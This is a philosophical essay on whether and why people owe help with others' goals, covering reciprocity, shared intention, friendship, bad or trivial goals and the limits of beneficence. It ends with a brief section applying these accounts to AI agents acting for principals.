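Someone concerned only with the total would choose C. Mutual advantage measured from the present situation permits B, because both people gain, but rules out A, because the landowner would lose. Reciprocity favours A, the only unequal arrangement under which both do better than they would with equal shares. The landowner cannot complain that A leaves him ten points worse off, since he had no fair claim to his present position.

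Rawls's reciprocity concerns the basic terms on which citizens live together, so it hardly covers a chance meeting on a train. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that individuals also have a natural duty to help someone in need or jeopardy when they can do so without excessive risk or loss to themselves. This duty applies whether or not the two people have ever dealt with each other. Rawls argued that people would agree to it largely because of the value of living in a society where they can count on others in difficulty, even if they never need the help. The argument appeals to a benefit that everyone shares, but the person in need doesn't have to offer anything.

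### People with nothing to offer

If duties come from exchange, it is unclear what anyone owes to people who can give nothing back. Gauthier accepted this limit of his own theory, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Many readers think this refutes his theory. Before Gauthier, Gouldner thought that the norm of reciprocity could not apply fully to children, old people or disabled people, and inferred that moral codes must contain other norms to protect them.

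Allen Buchanan developed the objection in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). Reciprocity views hold that people have claims only because they contribute, whereas subject-centred views base claims on features of the people themselves, such as their needs or their capacity to lead a life of their own. He added that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. Someone who cannot read may be a valued worker in a farming village but unemployable in a town where most jobs are in offices. In a passage that Schmidtz (2012) quotes in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Buchanan complains that justice as reciprocity is "conceptually barred from even considering" whether a society's choice of how to organise work is just.

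One reply widens what counts as a contribution. Children will work later, and old people have worked already. Anyone may become disabled, so healthy people have reason to support an arrangement that would protect them if they did. Becker argued in "Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability" (2005) that a suitably broad idea of reciprocity can support much of what disabled people are owed. The reply helps with most cases, but the risk of becoming disabled is a weaker reason to help someone whose condition dates from birth, because the people asked to help already know they were not born with it.

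Schmidtz instead limits the role of reciprocity. He places it at the core of a just society, but holds that no single principle is more than one element of justice, which leaves room for duties based on need. It also means Buchanan's main point stands, since duties to people who cannot reciprocate must then have a source other than reciprocity.

Rawls's theory is less open than Gauthier's to the objection that it excludes people who produce little. It ties full membership of society to two moral capacities, for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) explain in *Artificial Persons*, and a person can have both while producing very little. But some people with severe cognitive disabilities may lack these capacities, and Rawls largely set their situation aside when he assumed that citizens are fully cooperating members of society throughout their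 lives.

*Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* tries to reconcile the two sides by treating reciprocity as a limit on duties of distributive justice rather than their source. The point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Those who can reciprocate must therefore give reasonable assurance that they will, or others need not go on sharing with them. Those who cannot reciprocate are exempt from this condition and keep their claim to a share. This seems to me the most promising reply, but it bases the duty on equal standing, as Buchanan wanted.

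### Whether a returned favour is for the other person's sake

Hume's farmer helps his neighbour today so as to get help tomorrow, which furthers the neighbour's goal but isn't done for the neighbour's sake. Schmidtz counts an action as altruistic only if regard for others motivates it, and concern for others merely as a means to something else doesn't qualify. If a machine could bring in the farmer's own corn, he wouldn't help his neighbour, even if the neighbour's corn would rot as a result.

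The constrained maximiser is harder to classify. Once the other player has cooperated, she could defect and get 5, but she cooperates and gets 3, so she isn't simply acting for a return. But she cooperates because this is her part in a fair joint plan. She would do the same for any partner on the same terms, so her cooperation doesn't depend on caring about his goal.

Someone who repays a favour because she owes it is closer to acting for the other person's sake, since she owes the debt to him and can't repay it by helping somebody else. But the debt limits what she does. If the restorer assured the woman that lifting her suitcase was nothing, or if she had already bought him lunch, she might feel free to forget about his organ. A grateful person might be glad to be released from the debt and tell him about the archive anyway, because his kindness has made her want things to go well for him.

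These motives often occur together. Schmidtz gives the example of Robin Hood, who may want at once to help the poor, look good and hurt the rich. Returning a favour out of duty can also start a friendship in which neither person keeps track of favours any longer.

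## Shared goods and joint action

Several philosophers think that duties to further another person's goals come from what people have in common. On this view, a person should help because the goal is partly hers too, or because it belongs to a life that she and the other person share. Understanding the other's reasons shows her how to help, but it does not create the duty. The accounts differ in how much people must have in common. Some require only a stock of familiar ways of acting, while others require a shared good, which people hold and pursue together, such as a well-played duet. Two thirsty people who each want a drink want the same kind of thing, but they do not share a good.

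### Making sense to one another

The philosopher J. David Velleman describes agents who have very little in common beyond a wish to be understood. *Responses to Critics* (Velleman 2014) summarises his book *How We Get Along* (2009), which begins with someone sobbing uncontrollably. Once she sees what she is crying about, and that crying makes sense, she settles down to have a good cry. Grief is still her main motive, but a drive to understand herself now guides what she does about it. Velleman thinks this drive distinguishes action from mere behaviour. He compares the agent to an improvising actor who plays himself and tries to stay in character.

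An actor in a troupe must consider the rest of the cast to improvise sensibly, because what makes sense for one actor depends on what the others are doing. Velleman therefore expects people who live near one another to develop shared scenarios to improvise on. For example, a customer and a stallholder both know roughly how haggling goes. Velleman (2015) adds in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that communities construct their own types of action, because their members need to make sense to one another to interact at all.

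Agents like these will gradually come to share ways of acting even if none of them cares how the others get on. The stallholder can follow the customer's reasoning, predict her next offer and adjust his own to it without wanting her to get a bargain. Velleman gives the best explanation of how this coherence could arise from mutual understanding alone.

Velleman argues that a shared way of life will take on the shape of a morality, and that people will tend to develop reasons we can recognise as moral. But a scenario can be intelligible without being kind. In a village with a tradition of feuding, everyone would understand why a wronged man set a fire in revenge, and might be baffled if he let the matter drop. Similarly, neighbours who know a man to be mean find him easier to understand when he stays mean. Velleman can accept some of this, since he is a relativist who thinks moralities are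 valid only locally. A duty to help a stranger find an organ-builder would then hold only where the local way of life included such a duty.

### Plans that mesh

Bratman's partners have a goal in common as well as an understanding of each other. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together, on Bratman's account, if they meet five conditions:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
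2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention. (This excludes a pair who each plan to get the other there in the boot of a car.)
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

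The third condition requires only that the plans can succeed together, not that they are identical. The fourth may hold, for example, because the trip would be no fun alone, because neither person could manage it without the other, or because they have promised each other to go.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for sharing an intention, and leaves open whether people can share one in some other way. A traveller who meets these conditions is under rational pressure to help with the luggage and to avoid plans that would keep his companion from going. He need not know why she wants to go or, if he does, think her reasons are good. One of them may be visiting a sister and the other a museum. But the shared intention gives him no reason to help her find her hotel after they arrive.

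In Bratman's view, a traveller who knowingly fails to give this support is irrational but has not thereby broken an obligation to his companion. Showing that he had would require a moral principle and a defence of it, and Bratman doubts that any such principle covers every case. Some shared activities last only a moment, some are immoral, and in some one person has coerced or deceived the other. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, might also sing a duet after telling each other that neither is obliged to continue. Bratman (2008) mentions a comparison with employment at will, the American legal doctrine that either side may end a job at any time.

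He also argues that what partners do can often be explained without obligation. A cellist in a string quartet fits her part to the viola's because she intends that they play the piece together. She may also owe this to the violist, but her skill and intention are enough to explain why she does it.

### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks that an account like this leaves out what makes people partners. In *Walking Together* (1990), she uses the example of Jack and Sue, adding one condition at a time to see when Sue becomes entitled to rebuke Jack for drawing ahead. At first each wants to go on walking beside the other, but neither knows that the other wants this. Then both know it, and each knows that the other knows. Finally each says aloud that his or her goal is to go on walking in the other's company. Gilbert thinks that Sue is still not entitled to rebuke Jack, but that if he asks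 to join her and she says she would like some company, they are walking together and she may complain if he leaves her behind.

If Gilbert is right, two people can have the same goal, fully recognise this and tell each other so without owing each other anything, because they have no joint commitment. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) explains that people create one by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together, when all of them know that all have done so. They are then committed to pursuing the goal "as a body", which means acting, as far as they can, as a single agent with that goal would. Unless they have a special understanding, nobody can cancel the commitment alone.

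Gilbert derives obligations from the way people make a joint commitment. Each party has helped to settle what all of them ought to do, so each has the standing to hold the others to it. If José and Marta are walking to the bank and José suddenly stops, Marta can demand that he explain himself and keep going, but a bystander can't.

In Gilbert's view, these are not moral obligations, and they can exist even where morality forbids acting on them. If the listener had agreed with the wronged man that they would burn down the partner's house together, she would owe it to him to turn up, even though she ought to stay at home and he ought not to demand that she come. An obligation of this kind passes the test of rebuke only in the sense that a particular person has the standing to complain, even though he may be wrong to do so.

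Gilbert also holds that people can share a goal that none of them personally has. On this view, even if Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank and José plans to complain about his knee, getting to the bank would still be their collective goal. Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, replies that two people with these plans share no intention to walk to the bank, because their real intentions would explain why the walk breaks down. Their agreement may give them obligations, but he thinks that what partners owe each other is separate from what acting together is.

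### Stopping halfway

An example in Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) is a good test of the disagreement. Queenie and Rom are walking several miles along a dusty road to shop in a nearby town. Halfway there, Queenie stops and announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't decide this by herself. He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded.

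On Bratman's theory, Queenie would be irrational if she stopped while still intending that they go shopping together. But she has dropped that intention, so stopping no longer conflicts with her plans. She may have been fickle, since planners are under some rational pressure not to reopen settled questions without new information, but that does not wrong Rom. To explain how she has wronged him, Bratman must add a moral principle. A plausible one is available, because Rom has walked for miles after she led him to count on her company.

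Suppose, though, that Rom loses nothing, because he had to go to town anyway and rather likes shopping alone. He may still feel that Queenie should have asked. Gilbert can easily explain this, because Rom and Queenie made the plan together and she has tried to end it alone. Gilbert thinks Rom could fully justify his complaint by saying "We're on our way to the shops!", without mentioning any loss. She also argues that a principle about reliance would show only that Queenie had acted wrongly, not that Rom had a right to demand her company. Bratman could attribute what remains of the complaint to courtesy, which he agrees partners commonly owe each other, and with so little at stake, a minor obligation is hard to distinguish from courtesy.

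Cases of coercion support Bratman more strongly. Suppose a man threatens to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with him tomorrow, and you agree. Bratman thinks the man isn't entitled to have you turn up. Gilbert replies that you do owe him the game, but that you may be justified in staying away. She thinks he has the standing to rebuke you if you do, though he may be wrong to rebuke you. Her position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that such a threat could give anyone the standing to complain.

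The example of the singers who disclaim all obligations does not settle the dispute between Gilbert and Bratman, because both expect that neither singer would complain if the other stopped. Gilbert explains this by saying that the singers have made a side agreement to carry on as if they owed each other nothing.

Gilbert's theory fits the complaint people make when a partner walks off. Bratman seems right that whether the complaint deserves an answer depends partly on how the partnership began and what it is for. On either view, Rom's understanding of why Queenie wanted to go shopping adds almost nothing to what he owes her. If she had only told him that she wanted a new coat, he would have had no obligation to go with her. Now that they are going together, he should slow down if she tires, but he need not help her choose the coat.

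### Friends who want each other's good

Friendship can involve more than a shared errand. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure and on virtue. Business partners may like each other only as long as the business pays. In a friendship of virtue, two good people want good things for each other for the other's own sake. Aristotle contrasted this with a person's concern for wine, which he wants to keep well only so that he can drink it. Friends also know of each other's goodwill and spend their lives together, which for human beings means sharing conversation and thought, not just living in the same place. If Rom were Queenie's friend in this sense, he would want to know what was wrong when she stopped, and he might turn back with her.

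Aristotle called a friend "another self", but his examples count against some readers' suspicion that his virtuous man helps his friends in order to perfect himself. He mentions mothers who give their children to others to bring up, and are content to see them do well even if the children never know who they are. Samuel describes a general worry of this kind about virtue ethics, that other people's interests become mere occasions for being virtuous.

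Korsgaard (1992), in *Creating the kingdom of ends*, argues that people in personal relations expect reciprocity, which is possible only between people who hold one another responsible. She draws on an account of friendship that she finds in both Aristotle and Kant, and does not mean an exchange of favours like the one between Hume's farmers. If a man forgets to collect his friend from hospital and she shrugs it off as typical of him, she has stopped expecting from him what she would expect from an equal. For Korsgaard, holding him responsible is a way of treating him and not just a belief about him. A friend may therefore have a claim to help with his goals, but he must also answer for how he responds to his friend's goals.

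Kyla Ebels-Duggan, a philosopher influenced by Kant, disputes the idea that love is mainly a concern for someone's welfare. In "Against Beneficence" (2008), she argues that this idea fits a parent's love for a small child better than love between adults. On her view, a wife who promotes her husband's welfare as she judges best acts as his benefactor. She should instead share his ends, which means treating his choice of them as a reason to pursue them with him, and leaving him a say in how. If he is training for a marathon, concern for his welfare might lead her to persuade him to sleep late, whereas sharing his end might mean driving him to the track at six, even if she sees no point in running marathons.

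This goes beyond doing something useful for him. A kind neighbour could drive him to the track and then forget about it, but his wife would be disappointed with him if he dropped out of the race. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, place Ebels-Duggan among philosophers who separate love from seeking another person's good. Velleman separates them more sharply, because he thinks love is an attitude towards the person and not towards any result. Ebels-Duggan's view is more plausible as a guide to what couples should do for each other day to day. It fits less well when illness has left one partner with hardly any ends to share, since the other then has to look after the ill partner's welfare.

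Sharing ends can also become one-sided, as when a wife takes up all her husband's projects and he takes up none of hers. *Love, Fairness, and Sharing a Life* argues that standards of fairness properly apply to loving acts that aim at sharing a life. If a couple always moved house for the husband's career, they would be sharing less of a life than they thought.

For Ebels-Duggan's couple, recognising reasons matters more than it does for Rom. The wife can hardly take up her husband's running as her own unless she learns what he sees in it. But she tries to learn this because she loves him. A stranger who understood his reasons equally well would not acquire her reason to get up at half past five.

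### MacIntyre and the common good

Alasdair MacIntyre extends Aristotle's idea from pairs of friends to whole communities. In *After Virtue*, he imagines teaching chess to a child who plays only for the sweets she gets for winning, and so has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she comes to care about the goods of chess itself, such as analytical skill and a well-fought game, cheating defeats only herself. Sweets, money and fame are goods that one person has at the expense of others, but MacIntyre thinks that when someone achieves the goods internal to an activity, it can enrich everyone who takes part, as when the cricketer W. G. Grace advanced the art of batting.

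In "A Partial Response to My Critics" (1994), Alasdair MacIntyre contrasts two fishing crews. One consists of people who fish for their wages and would leave if they could earn more elsewhere. The members of the other have come to care about fishing well and about the village that lives by it. They depend on one another's skill and courage, and when one of them drowns, the crew and the village share the grief and the responsibility for his family. A member who helps another mend his nets is not giving up her own good for his, because the life they share is part of what is good for both, and neither could have it alone.

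*Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) adds an argument from dependence. Everyone begins life helpless, most people are helpless again at some time, and nobody learns to reason without years of care from others. MacIntyre concludes that people owe care in turn, often to different people from those who cared for them. In his view, what they owe depends on the other person's need rather than on how much care they have received. This distinguishes his view from Gauthier's bargains and Becker's proportionate returns, and it means that people owe care even to those who will never be able to give anything back.

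### Strangers

A sense of common purpose can make people generous to one another but not to outsiders. The woman on the train has no project in common with the restorer and isn't his friend. If she sat on the committee restoring his organ, Bratman would think her irrational to keep quiet about the archive while intending that they finish the work, and Gilbert would add that the other members could demand that she speak. As things are, neither theory gives her a reason to speak. Worse, neither gives Serena a reason to go back for Victoria, who has broken her leg on the mountain. Most people think a climbing partner would owe Victoria more than a passing hiker does, but that the hiker still owes her something.

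Aristotle noticed that goodwill between strangers may amount to very little. Spectators at the games take a sudden liking to a competitor and want him to get what he wants, but they would not do anything to help him.

Gilbert allows joint commitments among members of a large group who do not know one another as individuals and may never have met. But they must still have expressed their readiness to be committed together, which human beings as a whole have not done.

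A more promising reply is that all human beings already share some goods. Aristotle wrote that travellers can see how near and dear every human being is to every other. MacIntyre relies on a virtue that Thomas Aquinas called *misericordia*, which leads someone to treat another person's distress as her own and extends to any stranger in urgent need. MacIntyre argues that a community itself needs people with this virtue, because its members must be able to trust that others will respond to their need, whatever their relationship.

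Korsgaard agrees with Aristotle and Kant that friendship at its best is a perfected form of the basic moral relation among human beings. If so, friends do completely what all of us owe one another to some degree, and explaining what we owe strangers does not require extending a private arrangement to them. But friendship then only illustrates the duty to strangers. To establish that duty, Korsgaard has to rely on her argument that people's reasons are ones they can share, or on a similar one.

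In *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends*, Bachman (2018) tries to base morality on acting together. He argues that the moral law is a constitutive principle of shared agency, meaning that it both describes and governs acting together, much as the rules of chess describe and govern play. He concedes that his view does not fully capture the objectivity of morality. This limitation matters in the case of strangers, because one could say that she and the other are not doing anything together.

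The appeal to shared human goods works best for needs. Everyone depends on others for safety and for care when hurt, and people keep up the practice of rescue together, even if most of them never meet. Serena has benefited from that practice all her life, so she can hardly say it has nothing to do with her. The organ restorer's curiosity about a long-dead craftsman is not a good that all human beings share. If the woman opposite him sometimes goes to hear the organ, or belongs to a town that is proud of it, they have a little more in common, and these accounts give her a little more reason to tell him about the archive.

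## Bad, trivial, rival and invented goals

Nearly every account so far allows the listener to refuse to give the avenger his partner's address, but the grounds for refusing differ. These differences matter more when a goal is silly rather than wicked, or when it is one of thousands that the same person could help with.

### Bad goals

The avenger is the biggest problem for accounts that base the duty to help on who has a goal rather than on what the goal is, since he is as much a person as the organ restorer. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant restricts the duty to helping with other people's "permitted" ends. *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, by Baron and Fahmy, quotes another passage in which he requires only that the ends not be immoral.

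This limit does not require the kind of judgement that Korsgaard wanted to avoid, though it may seem to. She objected to a helper who assists a climber only after deciding that climbing is worthwhile. To decide whether stamp collecting is permissible, a helper mainly has to ask how it affects other people, and she can approve it without seeing any point in stamps. Burning down the partner's house is impermissible because he is a person with ends of his own, which the fire would wreck. The respect that would lead the listener to help the avenger with an ordinary project also leads her to refuse to help with the arson.

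This answer is less convincing for goals that harm nobody else. Kant believed in duties to oneself, and Baron and Fahmy note that on his view killing oneself is almost always impermissible. A helper who applied his standard would have to judge how a man treats his own life, which is much closer to judging whether his goals are worth having. Kant also let her decline to provide things she doesn't think will make the man happy. Baron and Fahmy stress that she may not force her own idea of happiness on him, but a friend who won't buy him another bottle of whisky is still acting on her own opinion of whether it will make him happy.

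Kant's ethics also gives the listener a reason to refuse to help for the avenger's own sake. Kant thought people have a duty not to tempt others into acts that may later torment their consciences, and a man who has burned down a house may well regret it.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi measured a society's welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. He counted only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. An avenger might still want the fire under those conditions, so Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, including those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He held that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of ill will. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as disagreeing, would count the avenger's satisfaction but expect the partner's loss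 to outweigh it. On Smart's view, the listener has a small reason to hand over the address, but it is outweighed.

Harsanyi's exclusion seems too broad. The avenger resents a real fraud, and the same resentment might lead him to appeal against the court's decision, which the listener surely has some reason to help him do. Harsanyi thought his exclusion might follow from a general distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but admitted that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had proposed one, gave no clear way to draw it. Even without a general criterion, understanding the avenger's reasons can help the listener decide what to offer him. If he mostly wants someone in authority to say that he was cheated, she can help him find a lawyer.

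### Rival goals

Two people can understand each other perfectly and still go to war because they want the same thing. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant recalls a pledge attributed to Francis I of France about the Emperor Charles V, who wanted Milan as Francis did: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also".

Kant was arguing against philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everyone has it. He replied that such a law would produce conflict, because each person wants his own welfare. Francis and Charles could both accept that a ruler has reason to extend his own lands, but this principle gave them conflicting aims because they ruled different lands. Even if each had granted that the other's ambition was as reasonable as his own, that would not have prevented the war.

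On Nagel's early view, each man's reason to want Milan would have been a reason for both of them. They would then have faced the same question of who should have Milan, everything considered, though they might still have disagreed about the answer. The wishes of the Milanese would also have counted, and might have favoured neither ruler.

On Nagel's early view, each of the two job applicants has a reason to want the other to get the job. Kant's argument about sacrifice suggests why neither has to withdraw. Kant thought that a policy of giving up one's own true needs to promote other people's happiness would contradict itself if it became a universal law. If both applicants followed that policy, both would withdraw and neither would get the salary.

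This reasoning doesn't protect an applicant with a large private income who wants the job for companionship. If her rival is about to be evicted, Scanlon's principle of rescue might require her to withdraw, depending on how much she would sacrifice. Many people would admire her for withdrawing but hesitate to blame her if she didn't.

When two job applicants both need the money, fair play has the widest support. In its defence, Schmidtz can appeal to the desire to deserve one's success, Gauthier to mutual advantage, and Scanlon to the complaint that a cheated rival could make. Fair play also fits each applicant's recognition that the other's reasons are as good as her own, since neither can then argue that her need entitles her to the job or to cheat for it.

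Fair play may include small acts of help. If the rival can't find the interview room, the other applicant can direct her there and give up only an advantage unrelated to who would do the job better.

### Trivial and invented goals

Suppose a passenger on the restorer's train wants everyone in the carriage to sing. He is sincere, a verse would take a minute, and he will be disappointed if they refuse. If every desire gave other people a duty to satisfy it, he could give them all a duty to sing just by wanting them to. Nagel denied that people have this much authority over things outside themselves. But the archive with the organ-builder's records is also outside the restorer, so Nagel's point can't explain why the restorer's search might have a claim on the woman opposite when the passenger's wish has none.

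One proposal is to limit duties to needs. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. This preference does not make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon concluded that people seem to judge how urgent a claim is by an objective standard, not by how strongly someone wants the thing. He admitted that the arguments for using such a standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular.

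Harsanyi gave much more weight to the strength of a desire. If someone had risked his life to escape a despotic government that barred him from university, Harsanyi saw the risk as good evidence of how much an education mattered to him, and thought society should give high priority to helping him get one. The example may be persuasive only because education is useful for so many purposes. A man who took the same risk for his monument would show an equally strong preference, so on Harsanyi's measure his project would have a similar priority.

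Political philosophers call a related problem expensive tastes. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", Rawls answers an objection that the economist Kenneth Arrow raised in 1973. One person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If both have the same income, the second will be much less satisfied, so a society that tried to make people equally satisfied would have to give him more. Rawls replies that citizens help to form their own tastes and can revise them. People with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and it would be unfair to leave them with less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

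G. A. Cohen objected in "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice" (1989) that some expensive tastes are bad luck. In his example, Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and can't help disliking fishing, the cheap hobby that Fred loves. Cohen thought Paul could have a claim to compensation, unlike someone who had deliberately cultivated an expensive taste. Rawls could answer that Paul can still plan his life around what he can afford, even if he never chose to love photography. This answer seems fair if Paul can afford a cheap camera, but harsh if he can't enjoy anything within his means.

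Neither of them was describing what friends owe each other. Rawls notes that people express affection on birthdays by giving things they know the other person wants. Paul's wife may have an excellent reason to buy him a lens that he could never claim from the state.

If we had duties only to meet needs, the passengers would not have to sing, but the woman would not have to mention the archive either. Kant often writes of people "in need", but Baron and Fahmy argue that he probably meant the duty to include people who need help with personal projects, because he thought a person's happiness depends on the ends that person has chosen.

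Another option is to limit duties to help that takes little effort, whatever the goal. This would include the restorer's search, but it seems to include the singing too, along with the requests of anyone who thought of a new small favour every few minutes. One difference is that the man who wants singing has a goal that consists in what other people do. He wants the passengers themselves to sing, but they already have their own views about singing on trains, and he has no special right to decide for them. The restorer would want the records even if the woman who happens to know where they are didn't exist.

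The two limits work better together. People may owe demanding help only for serious needs, but easy help for a much wider range of goals, as Scanlon's later principles of rescue and helpfulness suggest. This explains why the restorer could expect the woman to tell him about the archive, but not to spend a week searching it for him.

### More good goals than anyone can serve

Even people who ignored every wicked or silly goal would still meet far more reasonable ones than they could help with. According to Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, consequentialism permits only acts whose results are at least as good as those of any alternative, so it puts no limit on the sacrifices it can require. Excluding ambitions such as learning the piano from the overall good, as Nagel did in his later work, would reduce the burden. But Kagan points out that people would still have to promote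 whatever still counted as good as much as they could, and there is a great deal of pain and hunger to relieve.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Smart, Bernard Williams objected to what such a requirement does to the person who follows it. In one of his examples, George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. A utilitarian may tell George to accept because he would do less harm. Williams replied that other people's projects would then determine what George does, whatever he has built his own life around. A utilitarian can say that the calculation already includes George's distress. Williams thought this answer was reasonable for many of a person's projects, but not for the commitments with which the person most deeply identifies. He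 wrote that asking George to set aside such a commitment whenever the calculation requires it is "an attack on his integrity".

The objection shows that a life spent serving other people's goals could lose its connection with anything the person believes in, but it doesn't set a general limit on helping. The woman on the train can hardly say that her life is about having a quiet journey, while the avenger might honestly say that his is about revenge. Williams also didn't treat integrity as decisive. In another of his examples, an army captain offers to free nineteen of twenty captives if a traveller called Jim will shoot the other one, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right to tell Jim to do it.

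Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposed a permission that doesn't depend on having deep commitments. People may give their own interests extra weight, up to some limit. Kagan restates the idea with a multiplier, *M*. If *G* is what I gain by acting in my own interests rather than doing what would be best overall, and *L* is what others lose by it, I may do so as long as

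*L* ≤ *M* × *G*.

If *M* is 10, I may keep an evening that is worth 5 units to me when giving it up would bring others 40, but not when it would bring them 100. I may give up the evening in both cases, because the extra weight is optional. On this rule the woman would have to tell the restorer about the archive, since preventing months of wasted searching is worth more than ten times the value of a minute's peace.

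Kagan's main objection is that the rule permits people to do harm as well as to allow it. Most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so *M* must be large enough to permit keeping the money. But the same *M* would then permit someone to kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler could not exclude this by adding a rule against harming people, because he rejected such rules. The same problem arises on a smaller scale for the job applicants. If the salary is worth the same to both, the rule lets an applicant compete for it, but it also seems to let her hide her rival's letter.

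Kagan also doubts that Scheffler has justified the permission. People care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' importance to the world, but this doesn't show that morality should allow them to act accordingly. Harsanyi offered a utilitarian justification for a similar permission. People value being free to choose how to spend their time, and would reasonably accept a somewhat less productive society in exchange for that freedom. If *V* is the value of having a free choice, a person may choose an option worth up to *V* less than the best one. Someone can then read a novel without first proving that she couldn't do more good elsewhere.

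Any such permission has to leave people free to make the sacrifice as well as to refuse it. Kagan observes that if my reasons to pursue my own projects simply outweigh other people's needs, it is hard to see why I may still give up my projects to help. Gert's distinction between justifying an action and requiring it offers one explanation, because other people's needs could justify a sacrifice without requiring it.

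Kantians seem to have an easier time, because Kant allowed latitude in helping others. Baron and Fahmy point out that in *The Metaphysics of Morals* he tells people to strive with all their might for moral perfection but is less emphatic about making others happy. Even on the strict reading, on which only another duty can excuse a person from helping, nobody has to do as much good as possible. Katja Vogt adds that Kant's duty to develop one's own talents significantly limits one's duties to others. A pianist may therefore practise while others could use her help, although it is odd if she may do so only because practising is also a duty.

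Latitude in helping others still needs a defence. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) grants Korsgaard's whole account of morality's foundations and asks why it should not lead to consequentialism. If reason requires everyone to adopt other people's happiness as an end, perhaps it also requires them to promote that happiness as effectively as they can. Cummiskey can't see how everyone accepting this policy would defeat its purpose, since more good would result.

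If Korsgaard is right that reasons don't add up across persons, there is no total to maximise, but that doesn't settle how much a person may keep for herself. A thousand people in need may each have a claim on her help even if those claims don't add up, and if she can't help them all, she may still be able to help many more than she does. Kant's argument about true needs implies that they can't claim everything she has, but it doesn't obviously allow a pianist to keep her lessons.

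The table shows what the main accounts imply for each kind of goal. A person can set aside a reason without fault, but not a duty.

| Account | Avenger's fire | Job rival | Restorer's records | Wish for others to sing | Many strangers in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume and Williams | No reason to help, unless one shares his wish | Nothing, unless one cares about her or about winning fairly | A reason for anyone who likes to be useful | A reason only for those who would like to please him | As much help as one's own concerns support |
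| Nagel in 1970 | A reason to help, if he has one himself | A reason to want her to succeed | A reason to tell him | A reason to sing, if he has a reason to want it | Reasons to help all of them, which one must somehow combine |
| Nagel later | No reason to help | Concern for her basic needs, and probably no deceit | A slight reason, because it would please him | At most a slight reason, because it would please him | Strong reasons to relieve pain and meet basic needs |
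| Kant and Korsgaard | No help, because the end is impermissible | Fair play, without giving up one's own true needs | A reason to tell him | Passengers may decline | A duty with some latitude |
| Harsanyi | No weight for ill will | Rules that work best for society | A reason to tell him | Depends on pleasure and nuisance | A duty, with an allowance for free choice |
| Gewirth | A duty not to help | A duty not to deceive her | Probably no duty | No duty | A duty to secure their basic well-being at no comparable cost |
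| Scanlon | A duty not to help | A duty of fair play | A duty to tell him | No duty | A duty to rescue, up to a limit on sacrifice |
| Gauthier | No duty to help | Fair play, if she will play fair too | A duty only where people exchange such help | No duty without a fair mutual benefit | No duty to those who can offer nothing |
| Gilbert | A duty only if one agreed to join in, and morality may forbid acting on it | No duty without a joint commitment | No duty without a joint commitment | A duty only for those who agreed to sing | No duty without a joint commitment |
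| MacIntyre | No help with injustice | Depends on the community they share | A reason if they share the good he is pursuing | A reason only if singing is part of a life they share | A duty to respond to urgent need |

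## What the positions imply for AI agents

Suppose the organ restorer hands his search to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks for him. It sends an enquiry to another AI agent, which handles correspondence for a retired archivist who knows where the records are. The archivist's agent can work out what the enquiry is for and how much an answer would help. Whether it has any reason to answer depends on which account of obligation is right and whether that account applies to programs.

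### Goals that come from a principal

An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that principals still set most of the goals of such systems. For example, a passenger names a destination, and the driverless car works out only the route. So when the archivist's agent recognises that the search makes sense, it is recognising the restorer's reasons. If the restorer lost interest in the organ, his agent would have no further use for the records.

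The restorer's humanity, or his objection to other people's silence, may still give someone a duty to help him. But that duty would be the archivist's, and she would use the two programs to carry it out.

An agent can receive a goal from someone else and still have reasons of its own. A removal man carries a piano upstairs because a customer wants it there, but he also wants to be paid and to avoid hurting his back. Chai and Railton point out that people and other animals revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans, so agency does not require outsiders to set an agent's ultimate goals. An AI agent would have a better claim to reasons of its own if it had ends it could keep or revise on grounds it accepted, whatever its principal wanted.

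A sceptic may object that an AI agent's ends would come from its training. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, whose *Artificial Persons* applies Rawls's idea of a person to AI, reply that upbringing also limits what people find worth pursuing, yet people can still revise the values they were raised with. This is a fair answer for a system that can also revise its values, but not for a program whose only end is to complete a single short task.

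### What each account requires

On Williams's account, a program trained to be useful to everyone would have a reason to answer the restorer's enquiry, if trained tendencies count as motivations. A program trained to serve only the archivist might have no such reason, even if it understood the enquiry equally well.

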